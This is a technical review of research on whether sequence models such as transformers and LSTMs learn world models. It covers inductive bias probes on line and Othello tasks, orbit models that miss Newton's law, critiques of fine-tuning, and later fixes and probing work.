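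Suppose four rounds of coin tosses give the five positions on the line the labels 10110, 00011, 11000 and 01101. In each round, three imaginary learners label three histories. The first labels by position. The second labels by which tokens are legal next, so it gives positions 2, 3 and 4 the label most common among them. The third memorizes its examples and guesses on everything else.

| Learner | "right, right" (position 3) | "right, right, stay" (position 3) | "right" (position 2) | Raw R-IB | Raw D-IB |
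|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By position | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| By legal next tokens | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Memorizes and guesses | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even the perfect learner has a raw D-IB of only 0.5, because two coin tosses agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model. If the rescaling is linear, the three learners' pairs of scores are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

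Neither score means much alone, because a model can get a perfect R-IB by giving every history the same label, or a perfect D-IB by guessing. Adding the two scores and subtracting 1 gives a simple combined score, though the paper doesn't use it. The combined score is 0 when a model's labels match as often for different states as for the same state, and 1 for a perfect learner.

### Results on the line and in Othello

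Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next token: a recurrent neural network (RNN), an LSTM, Mamba, Mamba-2 and a transformer. An RNN reads a sequence one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. An LSTM is an RNN designed to retain information for longer, and Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a running summary. For comparison, they put untrained copies of the networks through the same probe, and these copies learned only from the 100 labeled examples.

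The trained networks had learned their original task well. Their top-ranked token was legal every time on the line and 99.2 to 99.9 percent of the time in Othello, but they scored much lower on the probe.

| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Line: combined | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB | Othello: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
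| RNN, trained | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Mamba, trained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
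| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

On the line, the trained transformer did worst. Its scores, rescaled linearly, mean that it gave two histories the same label 74 percent of the time if they ended at the same position and 66 percent of the time if they didn't. A perfect learner would get 100 and 50 percent. This is a poor result because 100 random histories almost certainly cover all five positions, so a model that extrapolated by position would have had the label for each one. All five architectures did well with two positions and got worse as the researchers added more. Networks with a running summary may have an advantage here because they can easily keep a count in it.

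Pretraining raised the combined figure for every architecture on the line task, but in Othello it lowered the transformer's figure from 0.55 to 0.33. If the probe measured only what a network had learned about the board, a transformer pretrained on 20 million games should not score lower than one with no pretraining.

The choice of test positions may explain this. In short openings, two games usually reach the same board exactly when they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could pass using only which moves occurred, regardless of order. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that are all reorderings of one another. But they also tested the first one to nine moves of each opening, for a total of 2,100 inputs, and these shorter sequences don't all contain the same moves. An untrained transformer is probably not very sensitive to order, so it could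 sort many of them correctly without representing the board.

### Does the score predict performance on new tasks?

A low score matters in practice if it means a model will do badly on new tasks that depend on the state. Vafa and colleagues tested this with three Othello tasks. After each move, the network had to predict which player had more discs, whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, or whether black had more discs along the edges. They summarized the probe with the ratio of R-IB to 1 − D-IB and reported absolute correlations with performance from 0.46 to 0.97. They concluded that models with a better inductive bias transfer better.

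In the published figures, however, networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. Recalculating the correlations across all ten networks gives values close to those reported, but they are positive correlations between the ratio and the loss. Much of this is due to the untrained RNN, which was the worst or nearly the worst on each task. Its D-IB is 0.99, so the denominator of its ratio is almost zero and the ratio is about 23, while no other network's ratio is above 5. If the combined figure is used instead of the ratio, the correlations with accuracy are about 0.00, 0.05 and 0.30.

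Pretraining, by contrast, improved accuracy on all three tasks for all five architectures. The transformer's accuracy at predicting which player had more discs rose from 75 to 96 percent, even though its combined score on the probe fell. It had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. One difference is that the tasks use simple counts of discs, while the probe gives each board an arbitrary label.

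### Grouping states by legal moves

Vafa and colleagues proposed that if the networks don't extrapolate by state, they may extrapolate by the next-token partition, which groups states that allow the same next tokens. The researchers first fine-tuned networks to draw the Othello board after each move. The drawn boards often contained errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real board, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

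The paper then splits D-IB into two scores, one for pairs of different states that share their legal next tokens and another for pairs that don't. A model that extrapolated only from which next tokens are legal would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second. All five trained networks scored lower on the first, and the gaps were statistically significant. The transformer scored 0.63 and 0.71 on the line, and 0.46 and 0.63 in Othello.

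These gaps show that the networks tend toward the partition but are far from using it alone. On the line, no network scored below 0.63 on pairs that share their legal tokens. The gaps on the line could also come from slightly inaccurate counting. Positions 2, 3 and 4 share their legal tokens, but they are also next to each other, so a network that miscounted slightly would confuse them more often than 1 and 5. Similarly, two Othello boards with the same legal moves are likely to resemble each other in other ways.

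The partition also can't be all that a network computes, because the current group and the next report don't always determine the next group. If the current group is {2, 3, 4} and the report is "right", a listener has to distinguish 4 from 2 and 3 to update the group correctly. If the report is "left", the listener has to distinguish 2, because it is the only one of the three positions from which that move leads to {1}. That leaves 3 by itself, so keeping the groups up to date requires tracking all five positions.

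A transformer can recompute the group from the whole history at each step, but it still has to use the finer information to do so. A network that nearly always picks legal Othello moves must therefore compute more about the board than the set of legal moves, at least in its intermediate steps. The probe suggests that fine-tuning on new labels doesn't make full use of this information. Vafa and colleagues see a similar result in work on the internals of an Othello network, which found a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single model of the board.

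### Similar states and an oracle

Exact matches between states are no use for orbits, since two simulated solar systems almost never have the same masses, positions and velocities. The general version of the probe therefore measures how similar the predictions are for states that are more or less alike. For two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, Vafa and colleagues define the extrapolative predictability

$$\hat{I}(x_i, x_j) = -\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big(h(\hat{m}_D(x_i)), \hat{m}_D(x_j)\big)\big],$$

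where $\ell$ is a measure of error and $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of functions for converting one prediction into the other. For orbits they allowed no conversion and used squared error, so $\hat{I}$ is just minus the average squared difference between the two predictions. It is close to zero when a model's predictions for the two inputs stay close together across the synthetic datasets.

How close they should be depends on what kinds of function the world model allows. Vafa and colleagues write $\mathcal{G}$ for this set of functions and build an oracle, a learner that receives the true state and fits each dataset with the best function in $\mathcal{G}$:

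$$m^*_D = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ell\big(g(\phi(x)), y\big).$$

The oracle's predictions give a second predictability, $I^*(x_i, x_j)$. The researchers sort pairs of inputs into bins by the oracle's value and average the model's value in each bin:

$$\text{IB}(\underline{s}, \overline{s}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{I}(X_i, X_j) \,\big|\, \underline{s} \le I^*(X_i, X_j) \le \overline{s}\big].$$

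The comparison plots the model's predictability against the oracle's, measured in practice by distances between predictions. If the model extrapolates as the oracle does, the points lie on the 45-degree line. Suppose the oracle's predictions for two planets differ by 0.1 on average. If the model's differ by 2, it treats similar states as different. If the oracle's differ by 2 and the model's by 0.1, the model treats different states as similar. For finitely many states and binary labels, the oracle's predictability can take only two values, and the general measure reduces to R-IB and, apart from its sign, D-IB.

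### The orbit model

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. The stars' masses varied by a factor of 10 and the planets' by a factor of 10,000. Each sequence lists the x and y coordinates of the bodies in turn, for 1,000 observations spaced either a week or six months apart. To turn each coordinate into a token, Vafa and colleagues divided each axis, which runs from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins about two million kilometers wide.

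They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on these 20 billion tokens, passing over the data 25 times. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, accounting for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming that a planet stays where it is, which is already a fair prediction over one step. At 100 steps ahead, its squared error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

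For the probe, Vafa and colleagues described a planet's state with six numbers: the two masses and two coordinates each for relative position and velocity. They made 100 datasets, each with 100 points from different solar systems, and labeled each point with a weighted sum of its six numbers. For each dataset they drew 50 sets of random weights and kept the set that best preserved which states were close to each other. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset and compared its predictions with those of two oracles, a linear one and a small neural network.

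The points lay far from the 45-degree line for both oracles. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

### Predicting forces

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives directly from the state. They first used the eight planets of our solar system and labeled 1 percent of the points on each orbit, at most about ten per planet. The transformer predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. An oracle with the same labels did well by averaging the forces at the two labeled points with the most similar states.

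To find out what law the transformer's predictions followed, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems with one planet each. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to relate its predictions to the planet's mass $m_1$, the star's mass $m_2$ and the distance $r$. They repeated this on five samples of 1,000 points, calling each sample a galaxy.

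| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)}\right) + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The same search applied to the oracle's predictions found Newton's law in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

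The table is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the model switches between laws. All five samples came from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned model made all the predictions. The model applied one function throughout, and the search described it in five different ways. This usually happens when no short formula fits, so the search picks up chance features of each sample. If $m_1$ is in the units of the simulation, it never exceeds 0.001, and the second formula varies by less than one part in 100,000 over that range, so it describes almost nothing.

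### The missing mass

Calculating the force on a planet from Newton's law requires the planet's mass, which can't be inferred from the orbits in the training data. Vafa and colleagues calculated each path from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, and left out the planets' pull on one another. *From Kepler to Newton*, a reanalysis by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), describes the Sun as fixed at the origin. The planet's mass then cancels out of its equation of motion, so two planets can follow exactly the same path while the force on one is 10,000 times the force on the other.

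Even with Newton's laws, the strength of the force can't be calculated from these data, because it depends on the planet's mass, which can't be found from the orbit. The planet's acceleration, $GM/r^2$, can be calculated, because the size and period of the orbit give the star's mass $M$. Acceleration would therefore have been a fairer target for the test.

The objection affects the three orbit tests differently, and it doesn't apply to the test on forces in our own solar system. Vafa and colleagues divided the forces on each planet by the largest force on that planet, so the mass cancels. The target at each point is an arrow toward the Sun with length $(r_{\min}/r)^2$, where $r_{\min}$ is the planet's smallest distance from the Sun. For the Earth, this length stays between 0.93 and 1, so the model has to predict little more than the Sun's direction. It did badly even though it had the coordinates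 it needed.

It is hard to tell how much the objection weakens the main probe. The planet's mass is one of the six numbers behind the labels, and the oracle receives it while the transformer can't infer it. If the researchers scaled all six to vary equally, a perfect physicist given the same inputs as the transformer would miss roughly a sixth of the variation. If they left the numbers in their original units, the mass would hardly affect the labels, because its values are tiny compared with the distances. The missing mass wouldn't explain points this far from the line in either case.

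The objection matters most for the symbolic regression, where the target was the unscaled strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues anticipated the problem and put two labeled points from each test orbit into the training set. Since $F r^2$ is constant along an orbit, a model can use one labeled point to calculate the force at any other distance without knowing either mass.

This makes the task possible, but the task now also tests memorization. The transformer receives the labels only during fine-tuning, so it has to store a separate constant for each of 1,000 test orbits, recognize the orbit later and divide the right constant by $r^2$. A model could have learned the inverse-square law and still fail to memorize the constants. The oracle's success doesn't rule this out, because the oracle received the masses.

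Their second answer is stronger. They trained another transformer on 10 million two-body systems with comparable masses, each between 0.0001 and 0.01 times the Sun's mass. Both bodies now move around their common center of mass, and their distances from it are inversely proportional to their masses. If one body is always three times as far from the center as the other, it has a third of the mass. The period and size of the orbit give the total mass, so an observer can work out both masses from their paths.

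Vafa and colleagues also tried an easier version of the probe. They labeled two points on each orbit and had the model predict the rest of the same orbits. The results were nearly the same as before, with the points still clustered away from the 45-degree line. Symbolic regression gave $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$. Like the true force, this rises with one mass and falls with distance, but it omits the other mass and has the wrong dependence on distance.

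This answers the objection in principle, but some of these orbits contain little usable information about mass. For example, two bodies 20 AU apart with a combined mass of 0.01 Suns, typical of the ranges used, take almost 900 years to orbit each other. A sequence of 500 weekly positions covers less than ten years, during which gravity bends their relative path away from a straight line by about 0.05 AU, or three bins. The sequences with positions six months apart cover 250 years and make the masses much easier to find. A test that used only those sequences, with acceleration as the target, would rule out the objection.

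### Language models as physicists

Language models are trained on text about Newton's laws, so they might do better than a network trained only on coordinates. Vafa and colleagues tested three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each prompt described a planet orbiting a sun at the origin and listed the planet's coordinates at 450 times. It also gave the strength of the force at ten of those times, but labeled these values "outcomes" and did not mention force. The model had to predict the remaining values.

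Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression gave $F \propto m_1$ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and $F \propto 1/(m_2 - 0.50)$ for Claude Sonnet 4.

The missing mass isn't needed, because the ten examples determine the constant. In the paper's sample prompt, the outcome is $2.908 \times 10^{-5}$ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance is 728.3, so the constant $F r^2$ is about 0.0212. A second labeled point gives the same value to within 0.1 percent. At the last listed position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the force should be about $3.23 \times 10^{-5}$. Anyone who guessed that the outcomes follow an inverse-square law could fill in the whole list this way.

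The three formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions. There were only five solar systems, and the forces differed by a factor of about 15 between systems but varied much less within most of them. A formula can fit such data fairly well by matching the average force in each system, and because $m_1$ takes only five values, it may not need to include distance. The models also had to write out 450 numbers in one answer, so some of the errors may come from arithmetic or from trouble keeping to the format.

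### Does fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

A published critique questions the method itself.

 

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning a model to measure its knowledge overwrites that knowledge. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged. They tested both on 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution.

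| Method of predicting the force vector | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The network's activations evidently contain much more information about force than a linear probe can get from the coordinates. Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning shifted the weights in the deeper layers by about 10 percent, and that the activations there no longer resembled the original ones. Speed and distance became harder to read from the neurons that had changed most, but mass did not. The researchers blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every planet orbits a star of the same mass.

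The contrast between 0.91 and 0.05 probably exaggerates the damage from fine-tuning. The linear probe seems to have been trained on 10,000 varied systems, while the fine-tuning data had only one star mass. Internò and colleagues also list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, whereas Vafa and colleagues tried rates up to 0.0005 and chose 0.0002. A higher rate changes the weights faster and can do more harm. The linear probe also didn't recover the whole law. Symbolic regression on its output gave a $1/r^2$ term plus a remainder that depends on distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies the masses by $1/r^2$. The probe's correlation for Venus was only about 0.4.

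Vafa and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning steps in their Othello experiments, which allows a rough check on the erasure argument. If fine-tuning erases what a network has learned, more steps should lower its score. The transformer's combined score barely changed, from 0.36 after 10 steps to 0.34 after 500. The LSTM's fell from 0.32 to 0.17 and Mamba's from 0.51 to 0.39, mostly within the first 50 steps. Erasure may therefore lower some networks' scores, but it doesn't explain the transformer's low score in Othello.

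The two groups are also measuring different things. Vafa and colleagues count the fine-tuning as part of the foundation model. If fine-tuning ruins a good representation, the whole procedure lacks a bias toward Newton's laws, and a scientist who used it would get inaccurate forces. But the network could also be adapted by leaving it unchanged and training a linear probe on top, and that procedure may have a much better bias. The orbit results therefore apply to a network together with a method of adapting it, and don't justify the broader claim that the network learned nothing about force.

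Vafa and colleagues had pointed out that a successful linear probe can't show which quantities a network uses, because many may be readable from its activations. Similarly, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) found that better readouts of physical quantities did not automatically make long-range forecasts more reliable in a similar transformer trained on two bodies of comparable mass. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers could run the 100 small datasets of the inductive bias probe through the unchanged network and train only a linear readout on each. If the points moved to the 45-degree line, fine-tuning would be at fault. If they stayed where they were, 100 examples would be too few to reveal the physics that was readable with 10,000 systems.

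## Why did the orbit model miss Newton's laws, and what changes that?

Liu and colleagues blame the orbit model's setup. They propose replacing the position tokens with continuous coordinates, adding noise to the training inputs and shortening the context window, which is how many earlier observations a transformer can use. They tested these changes on small transformers and simplified orbits. With continuous coordinates and noise, the transformers described orbits by their ellipses, as Kepler did. The researchers could read force precisely from the transformers only when they cut the window to two observations.

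### Positions as tokens

The orbit model receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, one for each bin along the axis. A transformer represents a token by an embedding, a list of numbers (768 here) that starts out random and changes during training. At the start, the embeddings of bins 3,500 and 3,501 are therefore no more alike than those of bins 3,500 and 10. The training penalty doesn't depend on the distance between bins either. It depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct bin, so a guess one bin away gets the same penalty as a guess on the far side of the solar system. The model has to learn from the orbits which bins are neighbors.

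Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of the model that Vafa's team released. The probe recovered the bins' positions with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. The bins cover 100 AU evenly, so the typical error is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. For points on a circular orbit, the embeddings separated the four quadrants but scrambled the positions within each.

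To find out what controls this error, the researchers used a simpler task, predicting points on sine waves. They varied the number of bins $V$ from 64 to 1,024 and the number of training tokens $D$ from 6,400 to 102,400. The results fit

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

More data lowers the error and more bins raise it. If the amount of data $D$ and the number of bins $V$ both double, each bin still gets the same number of examples on average, but the error rises by about 13 percent ($2^{1.33-1.15} \approx 1.13$). Keeping the error constant with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times as much data.

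The formula doesn't extend to the orbit model. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it gives an error of about $10^{-7}$, over a million times smaller than the measured 0.14. Liu and colleagues did see progress slow markedly when they trained on up to 100 million tokens with 7,000 bins. Bins near the edge of the grid may also contribute to the measured error, since few planets reach them and the probe counts every bin equally.

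Making the embeddings longer than about eight numbers hardly helped. Using fewer bins helped most, but coarse bins lose precision. With 128 bins across the same 100 AU, Earth's whole orbit would span fewer than three bins.

The orbit model's predictions were extremely accurate, so it must recover fine differences in position somewhere after the embeddings. Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", because a model can't calculate the distance in Newton's law without accurate positions, but that seems too strong. In Internò and colleagues' replica of the model, a nonlinear probe read force better than a linear one in the early layers, but the linear probe improved with depth and reached its correlation of 0.91 in a late layer. Tokens make the physics harder to learn, but the later layers can make up for much of what the embeddings lack.

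### Continuous coordinates and noise

A model that takes coordinates as plain numbers doesn't have to learn which positions are close. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better, probably because a long forecast uses the model's own predictions as inputs, so each error affects the next step. Tokens restrict each prediction to a fixed set of bins, which can remove small errors. Continuous predictions don't have this correction, and in Liu and colleagues' tests the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew off to infinity.

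The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, while keeping the true next position as the target. Write $\tilde r_j$ for the $j$-th position plus $\sigma$ times a random draw from a normal distribution, so that $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Training then minimizes the squared distance between the prediction of the transformer $f$ and the true next position,

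$$\sum_i \big| f(\tilde r_0, \dots, \tilde r_i) - \vec r_{i+1} \big|^2 .$$ The model learns to predict from slightly wrong histories, like those it will later produce itself. The best value was $\sigma = 0.1$, for orbits with semi-major axes (half the ellipse's longest diameter) between 0.5 and 2 units.

When the researchers tuned the noise, continuous coordinates worked better than tokens at every amount of data, even if the number of bins was tuned too. Without noise, continuous coordinates could work worse than tokens on large datasets, which would explain what Vafa's team had found.

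### Two past points or a hundred

Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration, which is the rate of change of its velocity, and velocity is the rate of change of position. The law is therefore a second-order differential equation, and continuing an orbit requires only the position and velocity at one moment. Two successive positions supply both, since the difference between them divided by the time step $\Delta t$ approximates the velocity. For small steps,

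$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\, \frac{GM}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\vec r_t .$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the star.

Liu and colleagues used $GM = 1$ and a time step of $\Delta t = 0.2$. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. Without gravity, its next position would be (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by $0.2^2 \times 1 = 0.04$, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals.

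A model that is given only two points has to calculate something close to that last term, because the amount of bending depends on the force. With 100 points, it can instead work out the ellipse and continue along it. Probes for the force and for the ellipse's parameters matched this expectation. The parameters were the ellipse's two axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points toward the closest approach and whose length gives the ellipse's elongation.

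| Points in the window | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Each description can still largely be read from the model that favors the other, and windows of intermediate length gave intermediate results. *Drawing Auxiliary Lines*, a follow-up project, also found that its baseline model leaned Keplerian with 100 points, scoring 0.273 lower for force than for the ellipse. A transformer can evidently contain several methods at once. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) found traces of three numerical methods in transformers that predicted a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on a spring, which, like an orbit, obeys a second-order equation.

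The longer window gave better forecasts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. The two-point method is sensitive to small errors. In the circular orbit, if the latest position is 0.01 too far forward, the estimated speed is 5 percent too high, and the orbit calculated from it takes about 18 percent longer. One such error barely changes an ellipse fitted to 100 points. The long window also had an advantage in this dataset because the model received 50 points before it had to forecast. By then, more than half of the planets had completed an orbit, so a long-window model could often continue along a curve already in its input.

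Two points are enough only because $GM$ is the same for every star in this dataset. In the original data, the stars' masses varied by a factor of 10. Two positions there give the velocity but not the strength of the star's pull, so a model would need at least three.

The original tokens would also be too coarse to show most of an orbit's bending in a short window. For the Earth, observed weekly, gravity shifts the next position by 0.0145 AU from a straight line, about the width of one bin. For Jupiter, the shift is about 1/27 of a bin. With bins this coarse, a model needs a long window to combine enough observations to detect the pull. Cutting the original model's window to two observations would probably ruin its predictions rather than make it Newtonian.

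Liu and colleagues used linear probes but not the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether their two-point model would use Newtonian state to extrapolate new labels. Their target was also easier than the original one because, with $GM$ and the planet's mass fixed, the force depends only on the planet's current position.

The biggest reservation is that people who already knew Newton's laws chose the two-point window. A researcher who didn't know them would probably choose the window that predicted best, and end up with a Keplerian model. The conference version of the study says that the key is a few simple assumptions, not more data or larger models. That fits the orbit result, since whether the model was Keplerian or Newtonian depended on the window, but someone still has to know which assumptions to make.

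In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, since fitting ellipses works for single planets but fails for chaotic motion. Another suggestion is to restrict only some of a transformer's attention heads, the components that select earlier tokens, to recent observations and let the rest keep the long window.

### Is Kepler's description a world model?

The paper treats the Keplerian model as a curve-fitter that lacks the mechanism behind the data. In the blog post, Liu instead calls it a valid world model and argues that "world models are not unique". People can predict where a ball will land by extending its path, without solving Newton's equations.

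Under the definition that Vafa and colleagues use, the post is right about these data. If the star's mass is known, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel contain the same information as its position and velocity. Take a planet at (1, 0) with velocity (0, 1.2) and $GM = 1$. Its semi-major axis $a$ follows from

$$\frac{1}{a} = \frac{2}{r} - v^2 = 2 - 1.44 = 0.56,$$

so $a \approx 1.79$. Its Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector is (0.44, 0), which means that the planet is now at its closest approach. The same equation run backward gives the speed from the ellipse. Two histories lead to the same Newtonian state exactly when they lead to the same Keplerian state, so any label that is a function of one is also a function of the other.

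If the stars' masses vary, the ellipse and the planet's place on it are no longer enough to predict the planet's motion. Around a star four times as heavy, a planet follows the same ellipse twice as fast, so the Keplerian description needs another number, such as the period.

Vafa and colleagues note that their inductive bias probe is insensitive to the choice between equivalent representations because it depends only on which states are equal. That is true of the version with finitely many states and arbitrary labels, but the labels in the orbit version were weighted sums of masses, positions and velocities. A learner biased toward simple functions of the ellipse's parameters could have the complete state and still extrapolate differently from the Newtonian oracle. The low score therefore doesn't rule out a Keplerian world model. This difference in representation doesn't explain the wrong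 force arrows for our own solar system, though, because the direction to the Sun is easy to find in both the Keplerian and Newtonian descriptions.

Other networks have also learned unfamiliar but usable variables. The network in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) represented gravitational motion with linear combinations of the distance and its rate of change.

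The two descriptions differ more in their dynamics. In Kepler's, the planet moves along a fixed ellipse. If a second planet pulls on the first, the ellipse changes, and predicting how requires Newton's law. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian model would generalize better to situations unlike its training data. Giving the planet a sudden push could test this. A two-point model would need only two observations after the push to predict the new orbit correctly, while most of a long-window model's history would still describe the old ellipse.

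### Adding structure and keeping the window

Christou and colleagues kept the 7,000 bins and the long window but added physical structure to the model in other ways. They trained their models on 100,000 two-body systems. Each model then received 32 time steps of a new system and forecast the next 128.

| Model | Mean squared position error (AU²) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | 1.08 |
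| Also trained to predict angular momentum | 0.14 |
| Coordinates relative to the star | 0.20 |
| Relative coordinates and a pairwise component | 0.06 |

Angular momentum is a planet's mass times its distance from the star times the sideways part of its velocity. It stays constant along an orbit, which is equivalent to Kepler's rule that the line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Better forecasts from this training therefore don't show that the model learned Newton's laws.

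Part of the gain also came from extra information. The angular-momentum labels depend on masses and velocities, which the ordinary model didn't receive. When both models received masses and velocities as inputs, the errors were 0.23 and 0.14, and the model with the extra training had the lower error in only three of five runs.

The pairwise component calculates a likely displacement from the bodies' separations and relative motions in the two latest time steps. The transformer uses this estimate alongside its full history, much as Liu recommends in the post. Adding the component cut the position error by more than two thirds compared with relative coordinates alone, but the forecasts conserved angular momentum less well.

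Learning force remained difficult. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.34 for the ordinary model and 0.54 for the best variant. A constant error of about 57 degrees would also give 0.54. The best variant used relative coordinates and an extra training objective, predicting how a body's representation changes over time. It was pretrained only once, and another variant made better standard forecasts.

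### Building in the laws of motion

Before any of this work, a different kind of network had recovered the law of gravitation from orbits. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons (31 bodies). The network represents each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a connection.

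For each pair of bodies, a small neural network takes the displacement between them and one adjustable number per body, and outputs a vector. The design makes the vector for one body the negative of the vector for the other, as Newton's third law requires. It also adds the vectors acting on each body and divides the sum by that body's number to get its acceleration, as in the second law. The number therefore acts as the body's mass and the vector as a force. Training only had to find the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance.

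Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the small network. From more than 100 million candidate formulas, the search selected

$$\vec F = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r,$$

which is Newton's law in vector form. The masses were off by 9.1 percent on average, and refitting them with the formula in place of the network reduced this to 1.6 percent. The formula also forecast the orbits better than the network from which it came.

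This design has all the features that Liu and colleagues later recommended: continuous coordinates, noise in the training inputs and a calculation that uses only the current positions. Liu's team showed that an ordinary transformer can represent force precisely without having the second or third law built in. But they had to choose in advance what to probe for, whereas Lemos and colleagues obtained an explicit formula and the masses.

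Vafa and colleagues cite this success as a sign that built-in laws help. But the data also differed. In the real solar system the bodies pull on one another, so a planet's mass can be inferred from the motion of its moons and neighbors. Lemos and colleagues found the largest mass errors for bodies with little influence on others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The simulated orbits in the original experiment contained no such information about the planets' masses.

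Deriving the law of gravitation from Kepler's description of orbits takes little more than Newton's second law. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) used that law to calculate forces. Its symbolic regression found Kepler's third law, then combined it with the formula for the force in circular motion to obtain the law of gravitation.

*AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system that derived Newton's second law, energy conservation and the law of gravitation from noisy data on many simulated mechanics experiments, using concepts it defined along the way. The variety of experiments fits Liu's suggestion that diverse tasks favor Newton's laws. But the system searches for laws in a symbolic language that its designers built for physics, so its success doesn't show that variety alone would lead a transformer to the same laws.

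## What do a network's internal activations reveal about state?

The strongest evidence that sequence models represent state comes from networks trained on Othello. Researchers can train a probe to predict the board from a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. When they edit the activations so that the probe predicts a different board, the network's moves change almost exactly as the rules require for that board. The network therefore uses a representation of the board to predict moves, but it may not rely on that representation when it learns a new task.

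### Reading and editing an Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained two eight-layer transformers on Othello, one on synthetic games and one on championship games. Vafa and colleagues later tested both networks for compression and distinction. Each network receives only a list of moves. The 60 squares where a player can place a disc are represented by arbitrary symbols that don't indicate which squares are neighbors.

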